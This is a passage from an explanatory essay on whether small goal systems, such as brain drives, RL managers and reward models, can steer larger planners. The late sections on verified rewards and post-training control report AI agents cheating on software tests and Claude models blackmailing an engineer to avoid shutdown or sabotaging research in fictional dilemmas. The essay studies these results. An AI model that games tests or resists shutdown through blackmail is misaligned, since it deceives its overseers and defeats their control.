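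In *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, Singh and Das (2026) point out that no randomised trial has yet shown lasting abstinence or a benefit that continues after people stop taking the drug. They call for trials that compare GLP-1 drugs with treatments that cause similar weight loss, which would help isolate any direct effect on desire. A much larger trial, with 622 veterans at 18 US medical centres, was due to start recruiting in August 2026, according to ABC11's *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?* (2026).

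### Did evolution succeed or fail?

Misfiring drives also feature in a dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superhuman AI, regards evolution as a warning. Natural selection shaped animals by a single measure, *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how many copies of an animal's genes reach later generations through its offspring and other relatives. Yet animals evolved hunger, lust, fear and a taste for salt rather than a drive to pursue fitness itself, and humans invented contraception, which lets them satisfy lust without having offspring.

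Byrnes wrote that the genome was, in a sense, trying to make salt-deprived rats seek salt, and had succeeded. Yudkowsky objected that evolution selected only for fitness, yet the rats have no concept of fitness. Instead, they have complicated machinery that helped earlier rats survive. He argued that seeking salt looks like a simple goal to people only because people have similar machinery.

Byrnes replied that AI developers could be compared either to evolution or to the genes that build a brain. They resemble evolution if they use an automatic search to shape the whole system and keep whatever scores well, and Byrnes agrees that Yudkowsky's point then applies. If they instead write a learning algorithm and a separate steering subsystem to train it, they resemble the genes. In that case the salt experiment is encouraging, because the drive controlled behavior even in an unfamiliar state.

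They agree about what happened to the rats. For a designer's goal to affect behaviour in this kind of system, the designer first has to express it in drives, and the drives then have to control the planner. Evolution's drives match fitness poorly in the modern world, but they control animals well. Eating too much sugar and using contraception are failures of the first step. A hunger strike would be a failure of the second step, if reason really does overrule the drives.

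Success at the second step is less reassuring if developers can't manage the first. One commenter on the exchange argued that wanting fitness directly would probably have helped animals even in the environments where they evolved, yet evolution never produced such a desire. This suggests that abstract goals are hard to install even when they are simple to state. A likely reason is that an animal can taste salt immediately but has no bodily sense that counts its descendants. The things people most want from an AI, such as honesty or concern for human welfare, seem to be abstract and hard to detect in the way fitness is.

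Byrnes expects that rewarding a system for exactly what the programmer wants would work only roughly, partly because the system could misinterpret the reward in new situations. His comparison also fits today's chatbots imperfectly. Human ratings shape them during training much as a drive might, but the ratings then stop, whereas a rat's need for salt influences it for life.

### What a baby controls

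Hinton's only model for keeping control of a smarter AI was a baby's control over its mother. Research on mice suggests that this control lies mostly inside the parent.

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while fathers look after them. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard traced much of this difference to a group of cells at the front of the hypothalamus that make a signalling molecule called galanin. Destroying these cells made both mothers and fathers much worse parents. Activating the cells with light in virgin males made the males stop attacking pups and groom them instead.

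In 2018, Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that these cells have different roles depending on where they send their signals. One group promotes grooming, another makes the mouse work harder to reach the pups, and a third reduces its interest in other adults.

A pup's cry is therefore only an input to the adult's brain, which determines whether the response is care or an attack. The pup can't change that by crying louder. The small system in control is a set of cells in the parent's hypothalamus. Cells there also control hunger and thirst, so Hinton's example is not the only one of its kind. But unlike hunger and thirst, the parental drive benefits someone else, as people would want a powerful AI's drives to do.

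So people can't rely on being weak or lovable to influence an AI. Someone has to build the circuit that makes it respond to them. Hinton's remedy allows for this, since he wants developers to give AI maternal instincts. But such a circuit would need to identify people correctly, and evolved ones make mistakes. For example, a reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown far bigger than the warbler.

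Even a perfect maternal instinct would give people only partial control over an AI. A mother usually feeds a baby that cries from hunger, but she has it vaccinated even if it screams, because she acts on her own view of what is good for it. An AI with this instinct might look after people very well while overruling them whenever it thought it knew better.

Hinton also said, according to Rogelberg, that most superintelligent AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they don't want us to die. This is a reasonable argument about what a caring system would choose, but a drive can also change without anyone choosing it. Chen and Macosko note that innate drives become stronger or weaker with puberty, body fat and social dominance. A male mouse that would once have killed pups comes to care for them when he becomes a father, but a change in an AI's drives would not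 necessarily make it more caring.

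## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Three decades before Geoffrey Hinton recommended maternal instincts for AI, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) described a hierarchy in which managers set tasks for the managers below them and completely control what earns those managers reward. The lowest level acts. Most later systems have two levels. A *manager* picks a subgoal every c steps, and a *worker* chooses the action at every step and earns reward for reaching the subgoal. In the strict version, only the manager receives the reward for the task itself.

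In the delivery robot, the manager might choose where the robot should be in ten seconds and receive the +10 reward when a parcel arrives. The worker would turn the wheels and be rewarded only for getting close to that place, and it would receive no information about parcels. The manager is therefore the worker's goal system. The names "manager" and "worker" are metaphors for two tables or neural networks that learn by trial and error, usually at the same time.

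### Commands in a maze

Dayan and Hinton tried their system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each region. Most managers had five commands. Four were to move to the next region to the north, south, east or west, and the fifth was to search for the goal inside the current region.

A worker earns reward for carrying out its command, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers", and earns nothing otherwise, even if it reaches the goal by accident. Dayan and Hinton call this *reward hiding*. It lets the lower levels become competent early, while the managers are still issuing useless commands. Dayan and Hinton also use *information hiding*, which means a manager sees the maze only in units as coarse as its own commands, and a worker doesn't know what its manager is trying to achieve.

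The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning because many of its early moves did not carry out any command. After that it improved much faster. It also improved faster when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the workers had already learned to cross the maze in any direction. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the systems, so the size of the difference is not very informative. The feudal system also took some routes that were longer than necessary, and each worker had to learn every command, including those that never helped.

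The manager's contribution can be calculated for a simplified maze with two levels. Suppose the manager divides the 1,024 squares into 16 blocks and sends one of the five commands every ten moves. Each command carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The worker chooses among four directions at each move, so ten moves allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and picking one takes 20 bits. The manager supplies at most 2.3 of those bits, or about 12 percent.

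The worker can supply the rest because it has already learned a good move for each of the 1,024 squares under each of the five commands. That makes 5,120 entries of 2 bits each, or 10,240 bits, learned from the rewards for carrying out commands. The manager needs to store only one command for each of the 16 blocks, which takes about 37 bits. So a tiny, slow manager can direct a much larger worker, provided that the worker has already had a great deal of training in carrying out the manager's few commands.

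### When subgoals shrink to single actions

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a related framework based on *options*. An option is a policy for part of a task plus a rule for when to stop. For instance, the option "leave the room" stops once the robot is in the corridor. A top-level policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, then picks another.

Early researchers usually supplied the subgoals by hand. When later systems learned their options and top-level policy together, the hierarchy tended to collapse, according to *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017). Either one option learned to do the whole task, leaving the top level nothing to decide, or the top level switched options at every step and so chose every action itself.

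A policy that decides at every step can do anything a slower one can, so the task reward alone doesn't favor a slow manager. Researchers have to add a penalty for switching or fix the number of steps between decisions. The manager's slowness is therefore a design choice, and training may remove it unless the designer enforces it.

### Subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, revived the feudal idea for neural networks and video games. Their manager does not name a place. It outputs a direction in a space of learned features, which might correspond to something like "towards the ladder". The worker's extra reward for following it is

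rᵢₙₜ(t) = (1/c) Σ cos(s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i)),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to c, s is the state in the learned space, g is the manager's direction and c is 10. The cosine is 1 if the agent has moved exactly in the chosen direction, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. Suppose the manager's direction is east. A worker that moves 3 units east and 4 north gets a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6.

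A worker that moves 0.03 units east and 0.04 north also gets 0.6, because the cosine ignores distance. A worker could therefore score well on its subgoal by moving in the right direction while making almost no progress. Any formula for rewarding progress toward a subgoal leaves something out, and reward hiding makes this worse because the worker gets no reward for helping with the real task.

Vezhnevets and colleagues relax reward hiding, the rule that a worker receives only the manager's reward. Their worker maximises R + αRᵢₙₜ, where R is its return from the game, Rᵢₙₜ is its return from following the manager, and α is the weight on Rᵢₙₜ. A version with reward hiding did worse than the full system, so a worker can perform better if it is also rewarded for the task itself.

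Vezhnevets and colleagues make two other design choices to keep the manager's signal meaningful. They train the manager separately from the worker, to pick directions that lead to more task reward. If the manager learned from errors passed back through the worker, its output could become an internal signal with no meaning outside the network. They also multiply the two parts' outputs together, with no constant term on the manager's side, so the worker cannot learn to replace the manager's signal with a fixed value.

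They checked whether the worker responded to this signal in Seaquest, a game in which the player controls a submarine. They recorded some of the manager's directions, then gave the worker just one of them for a whole episode. Different directions sent the submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. This is good evidence that behaviour follows the goal signal, which is the first test.

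The full system also scored well on games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while an ordinary network of about the same size needed over 300 million. But the ordinary network did better on Alien. It also did best of all on Seaquest and Breakout when it gave more weight to immediate rewards.

### When the meaning of a subgoal changes

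The effect of each subgoal changes as the worker learns. Suppose a manager sets a subgoal of moving 5 metres east, but its half-trained worker moves 1 metre north and happens to find a reward there. The manager's memory now wrongly links the reward to moving 5 metres east. By the time the manager learns from this memory, the worker may have improved, and the same subgoal will send it 5 metres east into a wall.

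Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tackled this problem with a system called HIRO. Its manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, as a desired change in the positions of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and its limbs. The worker's reward at each step is

r = −‖s(t) + g(t) − s(t+1)‖,

which is minus the distance still to go. If the ant is at (0, 0) and the subgoal is (3, 4), a step to (1, 1) leaves (2, 3) to cover, and the reward is −√13, or about −3.6. The subgoal then becomes (2, 3), so the target stays in the same place.

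Before the manager learns from a past experience, HIRO replaces its subgoal with one that fits what the worker actually did.

1. It collects ten candidates. They are the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random subgoals close to that change.
2. For each candidate, it calculates what the current worker would have done at each of the ten steps, and adds up the squared differences from the old actions.
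3. It stores the candidate with the smallest total in place of the original.

In the example above, "5 metres east" would probably become something like "1 metre north". The manager then correctly learns that going north earns reward.

HIRO succeeded in 99 percent of attempts at a U-shaped maze, 92 percent at a task where the ant has to walk around a block and push it aside, and 66 percent at one where it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top. A single policy without a manager made almost no progress. Without relabelling, the system still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that HIRO's relabelling beat a simpler method on a U-shaped maze, that of treating the place where the worker ended up as if it had been the subgoal.

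Nachum and colleagues also replaced HIRO's reward with the cosine, and success in the maze fell to 16 percent. We would expect this drop if distance matters, but it doesn't prove that the workers were creeping. HIRO's own reward is incomplete too, because it measures position but not speed. A worker that speeds through the target point can receive as much reward at that moment as one that arrives under control.

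Freezing the worker is a simpler way to keep the meaning of subgoals constant. Nachum and colleagues trained a worker on random subgoals for two million steps, stopped its learning and then trained the manager. This method beat HIRO at a simple apple-gathering task but did worse in the harder mazes, where the worker needed to learn new movements along the way.

AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a proof that Q-learning, the method Dayan and Hinton used, eventually reaches the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. So the problem may be temporary if the workers eventually stop changing, but a worker that keeps learning new skills may never do so.

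### Most of the benefit came from exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested four ant tasks and found that the ant mostly doesn't need a manager, although HIRO's success rates suggest that it does.

They first trained an ordinary policy, without a manager, alongside HIRO. About 30 percent of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If choosing subgoals makes a task easier to learn, this "shadow" policy should have done worse than HIRO. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it learned from the summed rewards of several steps.

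The researchers then removed the manager completely. One method switched at random between two policies every few steps, one pursuing the task reward and the other heading for random places. Another method switched in the same way among five policies that all pursued the task reward. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, but the task on which it fell short was different for each.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helps in these tasks mainly by improving exploration. A rough calculation shows how sticking to a choice helps an agent explore. An agent that takes ten one-metre steps, each in a fresh random direction, typically ends up about √10, or 3.2, metres from where it started. If it picks one random direction and keeps to it, it ends up 10 metres away and is far more likely to find something new.

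The study covers only a few designs and one kind of simulated robot, and it did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer its skills to new tasks. One part of the usual design, separate networks for the two roles, worked better than one shared network. But a high score for a manager and worker together doesn't show that the manager's choices steered the worker well, because random choices during training can produce nearly the same score.

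### A slow module without a reward to give

In 2025, the idea of a slow module guiding a fast one became popular again through Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their model, known as HRM, has two modules. The fast one updates its state at every step, using its own previous state, the slow module's state and the puzzle. The slow one updates once every T steps, using the fast module's latest state:

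z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, puzzle) at every step,

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast) at every T-th step.

With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as directing the overall strategy, but the two modules are not a manager and a worker in the feudal sense, because the slow module never rewards the fast one. Both learn from the same error, the difference between the model's answer and the correct one.

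In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, looked for the source of HRM's performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation. An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it to improve mattered much more than the two-module design. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

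Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, used one small network for both the slow and fast roles. It solved 87.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 82.4 percent for a version with separate networks. She argues that the slow state is just the current answer and the fast state holds intermediate work, so hierarchy is the wrong way to describe them.

Results on language are more favourable to the split. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with a billion parameters, half of them in each module. With about the same computation, a version that shared one set of parameters was unstable and scored lower, though it also made fewer passes. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) found that a two-speed model predicted text far better than one that applied a single block repeatedly, with an error of about 4.2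 against 7.6. With equal training settings, however, an ordinary four-layer transformer did slightly better than the two-speed model. So two speeds can be a good way to reuse parameters, but these results are little evidence about whether one module controls the other.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, came closer to testing control by interfering with each state while HRM worked. Their results show that the slow state strongly influences the output. In Sudoku, freezing the slow state early on lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. Replacing the slow state with one from a different Sudoku shifted the answer towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits.

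The roles were different in mazes. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth pass onwards, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last pass. Either module in the same design can therefore hold the working solution, depending on the task, so updating a module more slowly is not enough to give it control over the other.

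*Mimir* (2026), a language model that builds on this design, makes three fast updates for each slow one. Its developers cut the fast module's learning rate to a third, because any change to that module takes effect every time the model reuses it.

### Robots with a large slow part

Robot companies use slow and fast layers because large models are too slow to control joints. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid robot in which a vision-language model interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions 7 to 9 times a second. It passes its output to a faster policy that adjusts the upper body's movements 200 times a second. The faster policy therefore acts about 22 to 29 times for each slow update, well above the fivefold gap that engineers recommend for cascade control.

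A later version adds a third layer, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this layer has only 10 million parameters, whereas vision-language models usually have billions. The slowest layer has the highest rank and the broadest knowledge, and it interprets requests such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it", an example from eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*.

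The brain has the reverse arrangement, since the hypothalamus is small and has no information about things like dishwashers. These robots show that a slow part can guide a fast one, but not that it can do so when it is also smaller and has less information.

Research systems don't fill this gap either. *HERAKLES* (2025), an agent built around a language model with 7 billion parameters, includes a comparison with FeUdal Networks in which the manager is much wider than the worker. The language model also supplies the representations of the goals. In the other systems, the two parts are about the same size:

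| System | Source | Slow part | Fast part | Fast steps per slow step or goal period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | Vezhnevets and colleagues | 256 units | 256 units | 10 |
| HIRO | Nachum and colleagues | two layers of 300 units | two layers of 300 units | 10 |
| Version of FeUdal Networks used for comparison | *HERAKLES* | 256 units | 16 units | 10 |
| HRM | Wang and colleagues | four-layer transformer | four-layer transformer | 2 |
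| HRM-Text | Wang and colleagues | half the core parameters | half the core parameters | 3 |

We can therefore learn a lot from these experiments about whether a slow manager can steer a faster worker, but very little about whether a small manager can steer a much larger one. The manager in the two-level maze is far smaller than its worker, but both are only lookup tables.

### Why the workers follow

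Feudal workers follow slow subgoals because they are trained to and have no competing aim. A worker usually starts with random parameters. Dayan and Hinton point out that commands don't need to mean anything to the worker at first, since each comes to mean whatever behaviour earns reward when the manager gives it. The worker in FeUdal Networks also receives the task reward, but its manager learns to pursue the same reward, so the two seldom conflict for long.

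People are different in this respect, since a hungry person may also be proud or tired. Large language models are different too, because they have habits from their training data before anyone gives them a subgoal. This matters when a small language model delegates work to a larger one. The feudal experiments also provide no evidence on the fourth test, because a fixed formula calculates the worker's reward and a simulated ant has no action that would let it edit the formula.

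FeUdal Networks would be a good starting point for a harder experiment, because the worker already has two sources of reward. Researchers could set subgoals that lead away from the task reward, such as sending the submarine in Seaquest to the surface while there are still points to win below, and count how often the worker follows them. They could then make the worker ten or a hundred times larger while keeping the manager the same. A larger worker might follow the subgoals more often because it is more skilful, or less often because it is better at predicting where the points are.

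## Small reward models that train larger models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that a goal system with 12 million parameters can improve a language model with 6 billion, five hundred times as many. The goal system was a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. Optimizing for the reward model's scores made the language model's answers better for a while and then worse, even as the scores kept rising.

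### From comparisons to a trained policy

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps.

1. A language model learns to imitate example answers. The result is the starting policy, π₀.
2. The policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
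3. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

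In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy π then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, E is an average over prompts and answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's answers. It grows as the policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gave. If training makes an answer ten times as likely and λ is 0.1, that answer costs 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points.

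The ideal policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). With λ at 0.5, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Raising an answer's score relative to the others therefore makes the policy more likely to give that answer. The reward model can steer the policy this way without being able to write a good answer itself, because it only has to rank what the policy writes.

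The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers much like those of the starting policy, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less similar to them.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

*Overoptimization* means pushing a measured score so hard that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. Researchers had often seen it in language models, but measuring it carefully would have required a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against each one while tracking the gold score.

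They optimized with reinforcement learning, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the small reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, but the distribution of kept answers has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the policy's own distribution.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R well:

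best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is 0 for the starting policy. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, so they also tested one on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

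Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25. Under best-of-n, the true score then changes as follows.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Picking from 22,000 answers gives no better result than picking from six, and picking from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a d of about 20 and return to zero at about 55. The real constants differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has to move the policy much further to get the same effect.

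Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average would then have a true quality about 2 points above average. Choosing answers with higher scores would still bring better answers on average, however high the scores went. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. So as the planner improves, the goal system has to judge kinds of answers it wasn't trained on.

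Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

For a given distance from the starting policy, the widely used KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers of real systems have no gold model for judging when to stop, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

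### Enlarging the policy

Gao and colleagues tested whether a stronger planner finds the flaws in a fixed goal system sooner by training policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

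This is encouraging for the third test, whether steering still works as the planner grows, but two policy sizes can't establish a trend. Gao and colleagues note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing. Their reward models are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. One kind picks immediately, and the other generates its reasoning first. The gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. It matched the votes on 79 percent of pairs outside its training data.

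With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict immediately, larger policies did better. The 8-billion policy, twice the size of its judge, reached an Elo rating of 1736 from the gold model, the highest of any combination. The 4-billion policy reached 1488. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the gold model would choose the larger policy's story about four times in five.

With a reasoning judge of the same size, the two smallest policies were still near their best after about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and then declined. We would expect this pattern if larger policies learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. How well a small reward model can train a larger policy therefore seems to depend on how the reward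 model works and was trained, as well as on its size.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories didn't predict how good a policy it would train. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the immediate-verdict judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate run, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of it with 82.3 percent accuracy.

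The gold model may favour immediate-verdict judges because it is one itself and belongs to the same model family. A different, much larger model preferred stories from the immediate-verdict group in only 42 of 80 comparisons between the two groups, which is close to chance. High gold scores also may not have meant good writing. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated stage of immediate-verdict training had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize a policy for giving every reader the same story.

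### Better judges and more of them

A common remedy is to use a bigger reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score partly by writing longer and longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy got about 3 percent more problems right on a mathematics competition. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy improved more with an immediate-verdict judge of 14 billion parameters than with one its own size. This remedy works by narrowing the size gap, so it is unlikely to help a goal system that has to stay small.

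Some methods avoid a separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this doesn't prevent overoptimization. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

More comparisons also help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues proved that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

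σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 1 percent and K is large. With 600 comparisons, the limit is about 2.3σ. With 300,000, it is about 4.2σ, so five hundred times as much data doesn't even double it. Moving the policy further can't make up for missing comparisons, because the smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

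The formula includes neither the size of the reward model nor the size of the policy. As in the data-rate theorem, the limit on control is information about the goal. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The prediction fitted well, even after they made about a third of the labels wrong. However, they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

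Developers can also combine several reward models into an *ensemble*. They can average the scores, use the lowest one, or give less weight to answers on which the reward models disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

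J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Disagreement doesn't reveal the errors they share, either. If all ten overrate long answers, they will agree with one another, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the judges' scores alone. Finding it requires some outside measure of quality.

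Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. According to Gao and colleagues' curves, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add b·d·log k to the final score. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) support the idea, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that makes small updates to the reward model during training, using information from inside the policy. This makes the goal system faster but also dependent on the planner it is supposed to steer.

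### Rewards checked by rules

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests. Such a program can be tiny, and it doesn't score an answer higher for being longer or more flattering. But software tests usually cover only part of what the user wants, so a capable model can write code that passes them without doing everything the user wants.

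Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of cheating in 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions made clear that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. Even on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

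Vaid studied finished models and did not train them. During training, a cheat that passes the tests earns the same reward as an honest solution, so training will reinforce it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an August 2026 study by Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A rule can be perfectly accurate about whether code passes a test and still steer the planner away from the job the test was meant to measure.

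### After the reward model is gone

The reward model is usually not used after training. Any remaining control depends on what the policy learned, and users may put the policy in situations very different from its training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this control failed. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had learned good behaviour almost entirely from chats. When researchers made them act on their own in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the training had gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

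The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Text length is measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
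| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the advice was the training text least similar to the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

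The reward model was of little help here. When the researchers used its scores to choose which examples of good behaviour to train on, the result was worse than the 15 percent in the table. They think the reward model had not learned what good behaviour looks like when a model acts on its own. A goal system with this gap can't be expected to teach the planner how to behave when it acts on its own.

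In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. So the goal signal alone does not determine what the policy learns.

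These results mostly come from small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Training can carry over to very different situations, as it did with the advice, but developers can't assume it will. When the team trained models on dilemmas like those in the test, the models misbehaved less on the test but not in separate automated audits.

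### How often current models cheat

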